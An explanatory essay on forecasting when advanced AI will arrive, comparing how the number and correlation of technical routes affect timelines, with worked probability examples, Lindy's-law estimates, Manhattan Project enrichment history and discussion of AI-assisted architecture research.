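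The main objection is that the routes may share an obstacle. Branwen accepts this when a law of nature rules out the goal itself or when every version of a technology needs the same very difficult step. The Manhattan Project, one of Branwen's examples, pursued several ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, but all of them would have been useless if an explosive chain reaction had been impossible. Fusion power has had many designs for decades, some using magnets and others lasers, but they all have to hold extremely hot fuel together for long enough, and none yet supplies an electricity grid. Most of Branwen's examples are technologies that eventually worked, so they make finding a workable route look easier than it is.

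Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made a conjunctive forecast. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. They then estimated the chance of each of ten steps, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
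| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

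These numbers multiply to 0.4%. The definition requires cheap robots and low running costs, so even spectacular results from AI in mathematics don't refute the estimate.

However, some of the steps may not be necessary. A war could delay transformative AGI by three years without delaying it past 2043. Systems that learn more slowly than humans might still do the work if thousands of copies could share what each had learned.

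The steps also depend on each other. In a world that already has the right algorithms, investors would have strong reasons to pay for chips, power stations and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to account for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but it's hard to imagine such a world well enough to estimate accurately. If the four steps after the algorithms each had an 80% chance, the overall probability would be 9% instead of 0.4%.

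The number of workable designs has little direct effect on this forecast, because the first step already covers every algorithm that might work. Even if so many designs worked that this step was certain, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The other steps are obstacles that most designs share.

A very different design could avoid some of those obstacles, though. If Steven Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system, running costs and chip production would hardly matter, and removing those two steps raises the total to 5.4%. A new route therefore raises the total most if it avoids the obstacles that the other routes face.

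### Three routes with a 10% chance each

Suppose there are three routes to advanced AI, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in the next decade. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how the routes' outcomes are related.

If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 27.1%.

Now suppose exactly one of the three routes can work, and we don't know which. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and researchers have a 30% chance of completing the right one within the decade. Each route still has a 10% chance of succeeding (one-third of 30%), but at most one can succeed, so we can add their chances to get a total of 30%.

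Finally, suppose all three routes depend on a shared condition, such as much cheaper chips, that has a 12.5% chance of being met. If it is met, each route independently has an 80% chance of success. Each route's overall chance is still 10% (0.125 × 0.8), but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 12.4% (0.125 × (1 − 0.2³)).

| Relationship between the routes | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance for each remaining route after one fails |
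|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% | 10% |
| Exactly one can work | 30% | 11.1% |
| All need a shared condition | 12.4% | 2.2% |

If three routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is highest, at 30%, when no two can succeed together. The chance is lower when the routes share an obstacle, such as expensive chips, because they then tend to succeed together. If the chips become cheap, two or three routes will probably succeed, but the second and third successes don't make advanced AI any more likely to arrive.

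A forecaster who thinks only one design will work can expect advanced AI as early as one who thinks many will, provided that researchers are exploring the right one.

This comparison holds each route's overall chance at 10%. If instead all three designs could work, and each independently had a 30% chance of being completed, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 66%, compared with 30% if only one could work. More workable routes do bring the expected date forward if they are just as easy to complete and don't share an obstacle.

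### How should a failure change the forecast?

The last column of the table shows how to judge the two remaining routes if one has failed by the end of the decade and the results of the others are not yet known.

If exactly one of the three designs can work and one fails, each of the other two becomes more likely to be the right one. Its chance of being right rises from 33.3% to 37.0%, so its chance of having succeeded rises from 10% to 11.1%. If someone proved instead that the failed design could never work, each of the others would have a 50% chance of being right and a 15% chance of success, and the total chance of success would still be 30%.

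If the routes all depend on a shared condition, one route's failure makes the others less likely to succeed. The chance that the condition holds drops from 12.5% to 2.8%, because the failed route would probably have succeeded if the condition held. Each remaining route's chance of success falls to 2.2%.

The same reasoning applies if language models stop improving even as companies spend more on training them. Some possible causes would make other routes look better. For example, if learning from human text has a limit, systems that learn by trial and error might avoid it. A hybrid trained on the same text probably wouldn't, even though its architecture is different. A shortage of electricity would hurt nearly every route, as would a problem that no current method of training neural networks can solve.

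The cause of a stall in language models determines whether other routes become more or less promising. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the other routes together have a 20% chance of producing advanced AI within ten years. If language models stall for a reason specific to them, researchers and money move to the other routes, whose chance rises to 30%. If the cause also affects the other routes, their chance falls to 5%. The stall then improves the outlook for the other routes only if there is more than a 60% chance that its cause is specific to language models (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%). Whatever its cause, the stall makes language models less promising.

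The blogger Scott Alexander expects a stall in scaling to cause little delay. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would continue with whatever worked.

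Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a stall might also crash the economy and greatly reduce investment in AI, which would hinder every route. One person replied that scaling had briefly seemed to stall in 2024 without causing a crash, and that demand for existing AI would keep data centers busy, but conceded that a stall lasting several years would hurt the economy.

A fall in investment would set back less efficient designs most, because they need growing budgets to catch up. A search for a replacement that would have been short could then take much longer.

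Another reader noted that smaller companies can't afford to compete on scale, so they already have a reason to try unusual designs. None of these designs has overtaken the leading language models, which is some evidence that a replacement isn't ready. The evidence is weak, though, because a design's advantages may appear only in a training run that these companies can't afford.

### A race between routes

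A forecaster can also give each route a hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. A rate of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance in the coming year.

If a route's hazard rate λ stays constant, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded after t years is e^(−λt). For three independent routes, the chance that none has succeeded is the product of these:

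e^(−λ₁t) · e^(−λ₂t) · e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

Together, the three routes behave like a single route whose rate, Λ, is the sum of their rates. The mean wait for the first success is 1/Λ.

For route i to win at time t, nothing must have succeeded before then, and route i must succeed at that moment. Adding up this possibility over all times gives its chance of being first:

∫ λᵢ e^(−Λt) dt = λᵢ / Λ

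Suppose the three rates are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 a year. They add up to 0.10, so the mean wait for the first success is 10 years, compared with 20 years for the best route alone. The chance of success within ten years is 63%, compared with 39% for that route alone. The routes have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being first, respectively.

The two weaker routes together have the same rate as the most promising one, so it has only an even chance of succeeding first. Losing it would double the mean wait, but success would still be possible.

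If each route's chance of success per year stays constant, the arrival date doesn't affect which route is likely to be first. The best route has a 50% chance of being first whether success comes next year or in thirty years. But these rates probably change over time. Language models can already use enormous data centers, while a new approach may need years of research before it has any serious chance. In that case, the earlier advanced AI arrives, the more likely it is to be a language model.

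The formula also makes it easy to count the same route twice. If a forecaster gives transformers a rate of 0.05 and then adds hybrids as a separate route with another 0.05, the total rate doubles. But the two share most of the factors that could make either succeed or fail, such as the value of learning from text. Adding hybrids should raise the total only by the chance that they succeed where transformers don't.

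Uncertainty about the rates can be another shared obstacle. Suppose AGI is either fairly easy, with a total rate of 0.19 a year, or very hard, with a rate of 0.01, and both are equally likely. The average rate is still 0.10, but the chance of success within ten years is 47%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 0.10. The mean wait is 53 years instead of 10, because the mean wait in the hard case is 100 years. After ten years without success, there is an 86% chance that AGI is very hard, and the expected rate falls from 0.10 to 0.036.

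### Does needing a new paradigm buy much time?

Alexander's essay argues that even if language models can't become AGI, AGI isn't necessarily far away. People who reject language models as a route to AGI often conclude that it must be.

Alexander first asks how new the paradigm would have to be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The missing advance might therefore be about as large as the transformer or as deep learning itself.

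To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can follow from a constant but unknown hazard rate. If every rate from zero to some maximum K is equally likely, the chance that something lasts longer than t years is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which is close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. If it has already lasted a years, the chance that it lasts another t is about S(a + t) / S(a) = a / (a + t). The chance that it ends within t years is therefore

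t / (a + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another advance as large is 3/(9 + 3) = 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, making it 16 years old, so the same formula gives about a 25% chance of a comparable advance within five years and a 50% chance within sixteen. Alexander notes that many people who believe in language models expect AGI within roughly the same three to five years anyway.

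The essay also answers two arguments for a longer wait. Researchers may already have found the easiest ideas, but their number has grown very quickly, and AI can increasingly help them. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into building larger systems, and the data centers now exist.

The formula has had some success. Ord reports that the astrophysicist Richard Gott used a similar rule to predict how long 44 Broadway plays would keep running. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within Gott's 95% ranges. But these ranges are extremely wide. For something nine years old, the range for its remaining life is less than three months to 351 years.

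Reliable ranges also don't make the central estimate useful. Ord shows that if you estimated in each year of everyone's life that they had as many years left as they had already lived, half your estimates would be too high and half too low, but you would be predicting that a typical five-year-old has five years left. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) goes further and argues that both usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed and that nothing justifies using it indiscriminately.

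The formula is most reasonable when you know only something's age, as Alexander himself says in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and you know nothing else about geysers, you shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour. But with AI, we have more information than the transformer's age, including the history of earlier advances, the growth of the field, and some evidence about where language models fail.

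Alexander's own list of advances shows how much the estimate depends on which advances and years we count. The list dates the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, to 1967. Two large advances, deep learning and the transformer, followed in the next 59 years. If that rate is constant, the chance of another within three years is 10%. If we start in 2010 instead, there is only one, the transformer, in 16 years, and the chance is 17%. If we also count learning from human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024 as equally large, there are three in those 16 years, and the chance is 43%. Alexander's 25% is within this range, but so are estimates that would lead to quite different plans.

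The bigger weakness is that the next advance as large as the transformer may not be the one required for AGI. If only one in three such advances would remove the obstacle to AGI, the chance of getting one within three years is less than 10%.

AGI may also need more than one. With the same assumptions as the Lindy formula, the chance of at least n such advances within t years is (t / (a + t))ⁿ. This gives the following estimates for advances as large as the transformer:

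| Advances needed | Chance within three years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 9 years |
| Two | 6% | 22 years |
| Three | 2% | 35 years |

One of the main issues in a debate between AI researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was how many of the ideas needed for advanced AI are still missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that humans have found only a few of them. This argument is conjunctive, because a system that lacks any essential idea would fall short.

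Demski replies that AI companies have already changed their methods twice when they needed to. In 2022 they added training on human feedback, and in 2024 they began training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. Researchers don't have to foresee every problem, because they can try again when an attempt to improve AI fails. If language models become good enough at AI research, they can also help find the remaining ideas.

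Demski's point about retries, like Branwen's argument, is weaker if failures share a cause. Seven independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 52% chance of at least one success, but the extra attempts help much less if the same unknown problem could make all seven fail. Help from language models would still weaken the conjunctive argument, because progress on one step would make the others easier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude makes such help more plausible, although it's unclear how far skill at finding proofs carries over to inventing new ways to build AI.

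### How timeline models treat paradigm change

Forecasters usually don't model new paradigms directly. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a true paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture, is nearly impossible to predict and will probably come only after the current paradigm reaches its limit. The paper therefore focuses on changes within the current paradigm, such as giving models more computation while they answer.

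Forecasters can also ignore the routes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a forecast that does this and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Forecasters who use this method don't have to list the routes, but they can't use evidence that one of them is close to working.

Surveys leave respondents to decide how the number of workable routes affects their estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that the most recent large survey of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Models based on trends in computation mostly put AGI in the 2030s. The definitions differ, so paradigm change can't explain the whole gap, but the review lists the limits of current architectures as one of three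 main sources of disagreement.

The forecasting group AI Futures extrapolates from current trends. Its main milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, how much the leading company earns, and how long a coding task AI can complete. In a simplified version of the first trend, Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles programmers' speed and that the increase above normal speed doubles every five months. The milestone requires a twentyfold speedup, so the increase must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

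This calculation does not include changes of paradigm. The forecasters instead adjust the full model's results by hand. One of them lowered its estimates from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035, partly to allow for unknown problems. Kokotajlo has also considered adding a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of a trend.

A forecast can leave out paradigm change and still assume that researchers will invent new methods. Past trends in AI already include the effects of new methods, such as training models to reason, so extrapolating a trend assumes that researchers will keep finding such methods quickly enough to continue it.

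In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander points out that the airspeed record kept rising as engineers replaced each technology that reached its limit with a better one, moving from propellers to turbojets and then to ramjets. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. A trend can therefore survive several changes of design and still end because of something every design needs, such as money.

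A forecaster can adjust a trend model for the possibility that progress will need a new paradigm. If the model gives a 70% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030, but there is a 20% chance that the trend stalls first and no replacement arrives in time, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 falls to 56%. If there is also an even chance that finding a replacement takes more than nine years, as the Lindy formula suggests for an advance as large as the transformer, the forecast should include a 10% chance of a delay longer than nine years. The adjustment lowers the chance of an early arrival only moderately, but it makes a very late one much more likely.

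## What decides which design appears first?

A design's chance of appearing before its rivals depends on money, existing machines, early customers and deadlines, as well as on how good the finished design would be. The first design to work may therefore be neither the best one nor the one people go on using.

### Several routes to bomb material

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is an unusually clear example because its leaders funded several routes to the same goal and recorded their reasons. A bomb needed either plutonium, which a nuclear reactor could make from natural uranium, or uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a mass difference of just over 1%.

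Three methods looked promising. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas so that the heavier molecules collect at the wall. The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply.

American scientists initially favored the centrifuge for enriching uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, a National Academy of Sciences committee reported in November 1941 that it appeared practical and was further advanced than gaseous diffusion. By March 1942 the favorite was the electromagnetic method. The department's *More Uranium Research* recounts that Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley was enriching samples with it so well that Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the research, told President Roosevelt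 it might be a short cut to the bomb.

On May 23 the program's leaders recommended pushing every method as fast as possible. The official historian F. G. Gosling explains that they couldn't identify a front-runner, had plenty of money, and thought the outcome of the war might depend on the result.

| Route | What planners knew in 1942 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | Good theory, but prototypes shook, leaked and broke down | Lost its funding in 1944; now the only enrichment method in use |
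| Gaseous diffusion | Nobody had an effective barrier that resisted corrosion | The main American method for decades after the war |
| Electromagnetic | Enriched samples quickly, but perhaps never enough for a bomb | Did the final enrichment for the first uranium bomb |
| Reactor | No reactor had worked before December | Made the plutonium for the other bomb |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Few positive results and no contact with the main program | Supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other plants in 1945 |

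In November 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and his colleagues reduced the centrifuge work to limited research. They took gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the reactor straight to full scale without building pilot plants, according to Gosling's history, *The Manhattan Project*.

Experts still disagreed about the order. A review committee wanted to put gaseous diffusion first and build only a small electromagnetic plant, because it doubted that Lawrence's electromagnetic machines could produce enough uranium. James Conant, one of the program's scientific leaders, objected that a diffusion plant would produce nothing until all of it was running, while the electromagnetic method might yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. They compromised on a medium-sized electromagnetic plant. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* also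 notes that, one day before the first reactor achieved a chain reaction, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building reactors.

The uranium for the first bomb went through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. The methods worked best in sequence, although the planners had treated them as rivals, and even the one with the fewest supporters in 1942 proved useful.

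### Why the best enrichment method came last

The centrifuge lost because engineers couldn't yet build good ones. Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University, had estimated that a plant making 100 grams of very pure uranium-235 a day would need 6,000 machines. By fall 1942 an experimental centrifuge achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, and the estimate had risen to as many as 25,000 machines.

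The theory itself was sound. Waters (2003), in *The American Gas Centrifuge*, gives the formula that Urey's group had worked out for the amount of separation a machine can do:

δU = (π/2) · ρ · D · Z · (ΔM · v² / 2RT)² · E

Z is the length of the spinning tube and v is the speed of its wall. ΔM is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule, and E is an efficiency between 0 and 1. The other letters describe the gas and its temperature. Output is proportional to v⁴, so doubling the speed of the wall multiplies the output by 16.

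The largest wartime centrifuge was more than 11 feet long, weighed 3,200 pounds and needed a steam turbine to drive it. Its dimensions imply that its wall moved at about 200 meters per second. Modern European centrifuges are about as long, but their walls move at more than 500 meters per second. The formula implies that the higher speed alone should raise output at least 46-fold. The wartime machine did about one separative work unit (SWU, the industry's measure of separation) a year, and the modern ones do 40 to 100.

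In 1941 scientists knew roughly how good centrifuges could become, but not how soon anyone could make a strong enough tube and a reliable enough bearing. The timing mattered more because the race had to end within about three years.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, solved many of the gas centrifuge's practical problems while working in the Soviet Union, and repeated the work at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960. The centrifuge was 13 inches long and used less than 10 watts, or under 200 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (a measure of enrichment). Gaseous diffusion needs about 2,500, and modern centrifuges need about 50, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

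Yet the United States was slow to switch to centrifuges. A declassified Atomic Energy Commission paper, published by the National Security Archive (2022), attributes the delay to small budgets, to estimates that centrifuges couldn't compete with diffusion, and to the lack of any foreseeable need for another plant. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, adds that the government rebuilt its program after spies learned of Soviet progress, because it feared losing control of the Western market. Over the next 25 years, American centrifuges outperformed all others but were never a commercial success.

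According to Waters, the government gave up on the centrifuge in 1985 partly because a new process using lasers looked promising. No laser process has yet entered commercial use, so the government chose partly on the basis of a design that didn't work yet. A glut of enrichment capacity and a shrinking market also contributed to the decision. Waters was chief scientist at USEC, a company trying to revive American centrifuges, and had an interest in presenting the decision as a mistake.

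The last American diffusion plant, at Paducah, Kentucky, stopped commercial operation in 2013, according to the Belfer Center. An owner who has already paid for a plant will keep running it until its running costs exceed the full cost of a replacement. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $100 per SWU for diffusion and $2 for a centrifuge. The market price per SWU fell from $160 in 2010 to $60 in 2016, so at that rate a diffusion plant could cover its electricity bill in 2010 but not in 2016.

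### Two bombs, three days apart

The project also had two designs for the bomb itself. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of material into another, while an implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of the material from all sides. Engineers understood guns, so they gave implosion a low priority, and Seth Neddermeyer ran the early tests in relative obscurity.

In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240, which would have set off a gun-type bomb too early. The project dropped the plutonium gun on July 17. Implosion was the only way left to use the plutonium, which had cost an enormous amount to produce. J. Robert Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory around implosion, although the Department of Energy says it still "looked like a long shot".

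According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, the first nuclear explosion, a test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, used an implosion design. The first bomb used in war, dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, was a gun-type uranium bomb, and an implosion bomb followed at Nagasaki on August 9. So which design came first depends on whether you count a test or a weapon used in war. The same problem will probably arise with AI, since one design may be the first to do something in a laboratory and another the first to do it cheaply enough to sell.

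Implosion was ready a year after the gun design failed because people had been working on it all along. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because one government paid for every nuclear route and had a clear goal and a deadline, while AI companies compete and need customers or investors to pay for each step.

### Luck with hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods for training deep networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge number of simple multiplications involved. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to suit this work well.

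In 2012, researchers at Google used 1,000 machines for three days to train a network with a billion connections that learned to recognize cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips. Before this change, the results of comparing neural networks with rival methods would have depended as much on the available chips as on the methods themselves.

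The transformer's early lead over LSTMs also came partly from these chips. Other designs suited the hardware less well. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how hard it was to efficiently run capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognizing images, on existing chips and software, which hadn't been built for the networks' central operation.

But researchers can also change a design to suit the hardware. Dao and Gu did this with Mamba-2, which does most of its computation as large matrix multiplications, the operation chips do best. Newer recurrent models caught up with transformers partly through changes like this. Chip makers have also adapted their hardware to suit designs. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, includes a "Transformer Engine", though this mainly speeds up low-precision matrix multiplication, which helps most other neural networks too. Hardware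 is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a design that doesn't rely on matrix multiplication, such as a program that searches through logical rules.

### Early leads that grow

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can make a worse technology win. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. If each had 30 adopters, they would be equally good, and with more adopters each, B would be better. But every user in turn compares A at 10 or more with B at 4, so nobody ever chooses B.

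If users have different preferences, chance can decide which of two technologies, A or B, wins. Suppose half the users value A 3 points more than B, half value B 3 points more than A, they arrive in random order, and each adoption adds 1 point to the technology chosen. Once either technology is four adoptions ahead, every later user chooses it, including those who prefer the other. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. If A gains a lead of two adoptions, its chance rises to 75%.

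As an AI design is adopted, it gains tested settings, faster software and engineers who know what usually goes wrong. Olmo Hybrid fell behind in competition mathematics after training with a recipe developed for a transformer, possibly because it lacked these advantages.

Arthur's users consider only their own immediate benefit, but a company that trains a new model every few months would itself get the later gains from B, so it has a reason to accept a weaker first version. Economists also dispute the best-known real example of such lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better was poor and came partly from August Dvorak himself.

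In 1978, William Abernathy and James Utterback offered a related explanation for why competitors start to resemble each other. In their account, companies in a young industry compete over what the product should be until a dominant design emerges, then mainly over how well and cheaply they can make it. American factories built about 4,200 cars in 1900, of which fewer than a quarter had gasoline engines and the rest ran on steam or electricity. Within two decades, almost every new car ran on gasoline, and engineers were concentrating on factories and parts.

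Similarly, the structure of leading open language models barely changed while companies worked on data, larger training runs and cheaper ways to serve users. Hybrid models have since changed the layers that carry information between words, but their training is much the same. A dominant design can therefore persist in broad outline while engineers replace parts of it.

### Paying for the next step

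A route has an advantage if unfinished versions of it are useful. Conant made this point about electromagnetic separation, which could supply some enriched uranium long before a diffusion plant could supply any. Centrifuges later had the same advantage, because a small plant is economical and its owner can add machines in stages.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, when it was far too unreliable to do most jobs. Each later model attracted more customers, whose payments helped persuade investors to fund the next one. DeepMind's AlphaZero was far better at chess than GPT-3 was at anything, but superhuman chess had no comparable market. OpenAI closed its robotics team around 2021 and moved the staff to areas where data was easier to get. Trial-and-error learning and robotics didn't bring in enough money to pay for much larger experiments, though this doesn't show that they were worse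 routes to general intelligence.

The need to rebuild tools also holds back new architectures. When MiniMax returned from a hybrid to full attention with its M2 model in October 2025, its engineers said that software for the alternative was less mature, and that methods for storing numbers at low precision and reusing work on repeated text needed more development. They also reported that their hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but that larger versions were worse at reasoning over several steps. Better tools would have fixed the software problems but not the weaker reasoning, so lock-in explains only part of the decision.

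### If history ran again

These mechanisms suggest that small accidents could change which design comes first. They don't show how different the eventual result would be. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews research on this question. He thinks that policy and chance can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of inventions, but that major technological paradigms will tend to appear eventually.

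The case for contingency is that inventors have tried only a haphazard selection of the huge number of ways to combine existing technologies, and that combinations with an early lead tend to attract further work. The case for convergence is that few combinations may be useful, that different lines of research can lead to the same laws of nature, and that people, unlike evolution, can look ahead.

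Data on simultaneous discovery supports both sides. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 academics, in which 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology found that 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance of being rediscovered each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will find it within 20 years.

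Separated research communities also diverge. During World War I, scientists on opposite sides wrote about increasingly different subjects. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that none of the American experts he had asked over 20 years could solve.

However, people compete much harder for ideas that look important. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of technology are robust but their smaller offshoots are not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after their discovery.

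If the transformer had not been invented when it was, somebody else would probably have found something similar within a few years. Attention was already a popular addition to recurrent translation models, and many companies wanted a design that trained faster on parallel chips. An idea that could replace language models may depend more on a few people pursuing it if most researchers don't currently think it is important.

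Clancy's conclusion also means that it is harder to predict which design will come first than which designs will eventually exist, because order is one of the things chance affects most. Gwern Branwen's *Timing Technology* makes a similar point about business. In the 1980s, researchers at MIT's Media Lab correctly foresaw much of the networked world of the 2000s, but most of the money went to people who tried the same ideas at a better time. Branwen recommends continuing many lines of research and returning to failed ideas when conditions have changed, which would have been good advice for centrifuges and neural networks.

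### Will companies leave a design that still works?

Scott Alexander expects the leading AI companies to stay with their current approach while it keeps getting better, then quickly try the alternatives if it stops improving. The evidence for each prediction is mixed.

A simple calculation shows why a company might test a new design without switching to it. Suppose the design has a 20% chance of doubling the efficiency of the next training run and an 80% chance of being useless. If the company keeps its current design, it gets the equivalent of 1 ordinary run. If it switches without testing, it can expect 0.4 (0.2 × 2). If it spends 5% of its computation on a pilot that reveals whether the design works, it can expect 1.14 (0.95 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)). The pilot stops being worthwhile when the chance of success falls to about 5%, so companies should test plausible improvements and ignore very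 unlikely ones. Real pilots are less informative than this one, since some recurrent layers that do well in small models fall behind in larger ones.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental text-diffusion model. It wrote very quickly and did about as well as a small conventional model on several coding tests, but worse on science questions. Google continued to develop its main Gemini models. By contrast, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai moved important models to hybrid architectures while transformers were still improving. So companies will leave a design that still works if the replacement saves money and lets them keep most of their data, training methods and software.

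None of them has stopped relying on text, and most people who want to stop have started their own companies. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which began with basic research and no product. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning from an "age of scaling" to an age of research.

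LeCun's company and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised a billion dollars or more, which is plenty for finding an idea. In 2017, Google's researchers trained their largest transformer for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Scaling an idea up is harder. If the largest training runs and a smaller company's budget both keep growing fivefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computation is about 1.4 years behind them. A startup that proves a new design at small scale may therefore have to sell itself to a larger company or see one copy its results.

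Alexander's second prediction, that companies would switch quickly after a stall, depends on how much work they have already done on the alternative. The Manhattan Project turned implosion from an unlikely option into a working bomb in 12 months, building on earlier tests and an existing laboratory. The American centrifuge program had plenty of money and excellent machines, but it ran for 25 years without replacing diffusion. A rival's progress revived the program while American diffusion plants were still working well. A successful demonstration by LeCun's company could have the same effect on other AI companies before language models show signs of stalling.

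### When AI does the research

Computers have helped design neural networks for years. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to propose architectures for recognizing images. They tested 12,800 architectures on 800 graphics chips, and the best came close to the leading human designs. In 2021 David So and colleagues, also at Google, used an evolutionary search to modify the transformer. Their version, Primer, matched the performance of a standard 1.9-billion-parameter transformer with about a third of the training computation. Most of the gain came from two small changes: squaring the output of one function and mixing each word's information with that of its nearest neighbors.

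Language models can now run such searches. In 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues described ASI-Arch, a system of AI agents that proposed, coded and tested variants of DeltaNet. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of chip time, they reported 106 designs that improved on earlier ones. Most experiments used tiny models of about 20 million parameters, so many of the improvements may disappear in larger models.

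Each of these searches began from a design people had chosen and found something fairly close to it. They can speed up work on whichever approach people choose, but they haven't discovered a new paradigm.

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests a broader research skill. An AI model receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems, designs experiments, and draws conclusions from the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The score is how much experimental computation the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts. At the recent pace of growth in computation, a 2.3-fold increase takes about six months.

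The advantage is also growing quickly. The multiplier doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since then. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in a year. But the 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which implies yearly growth of anywhere from 5-fold to about 130-fold, and less than a year of data is too little to tell how long the trend will last.

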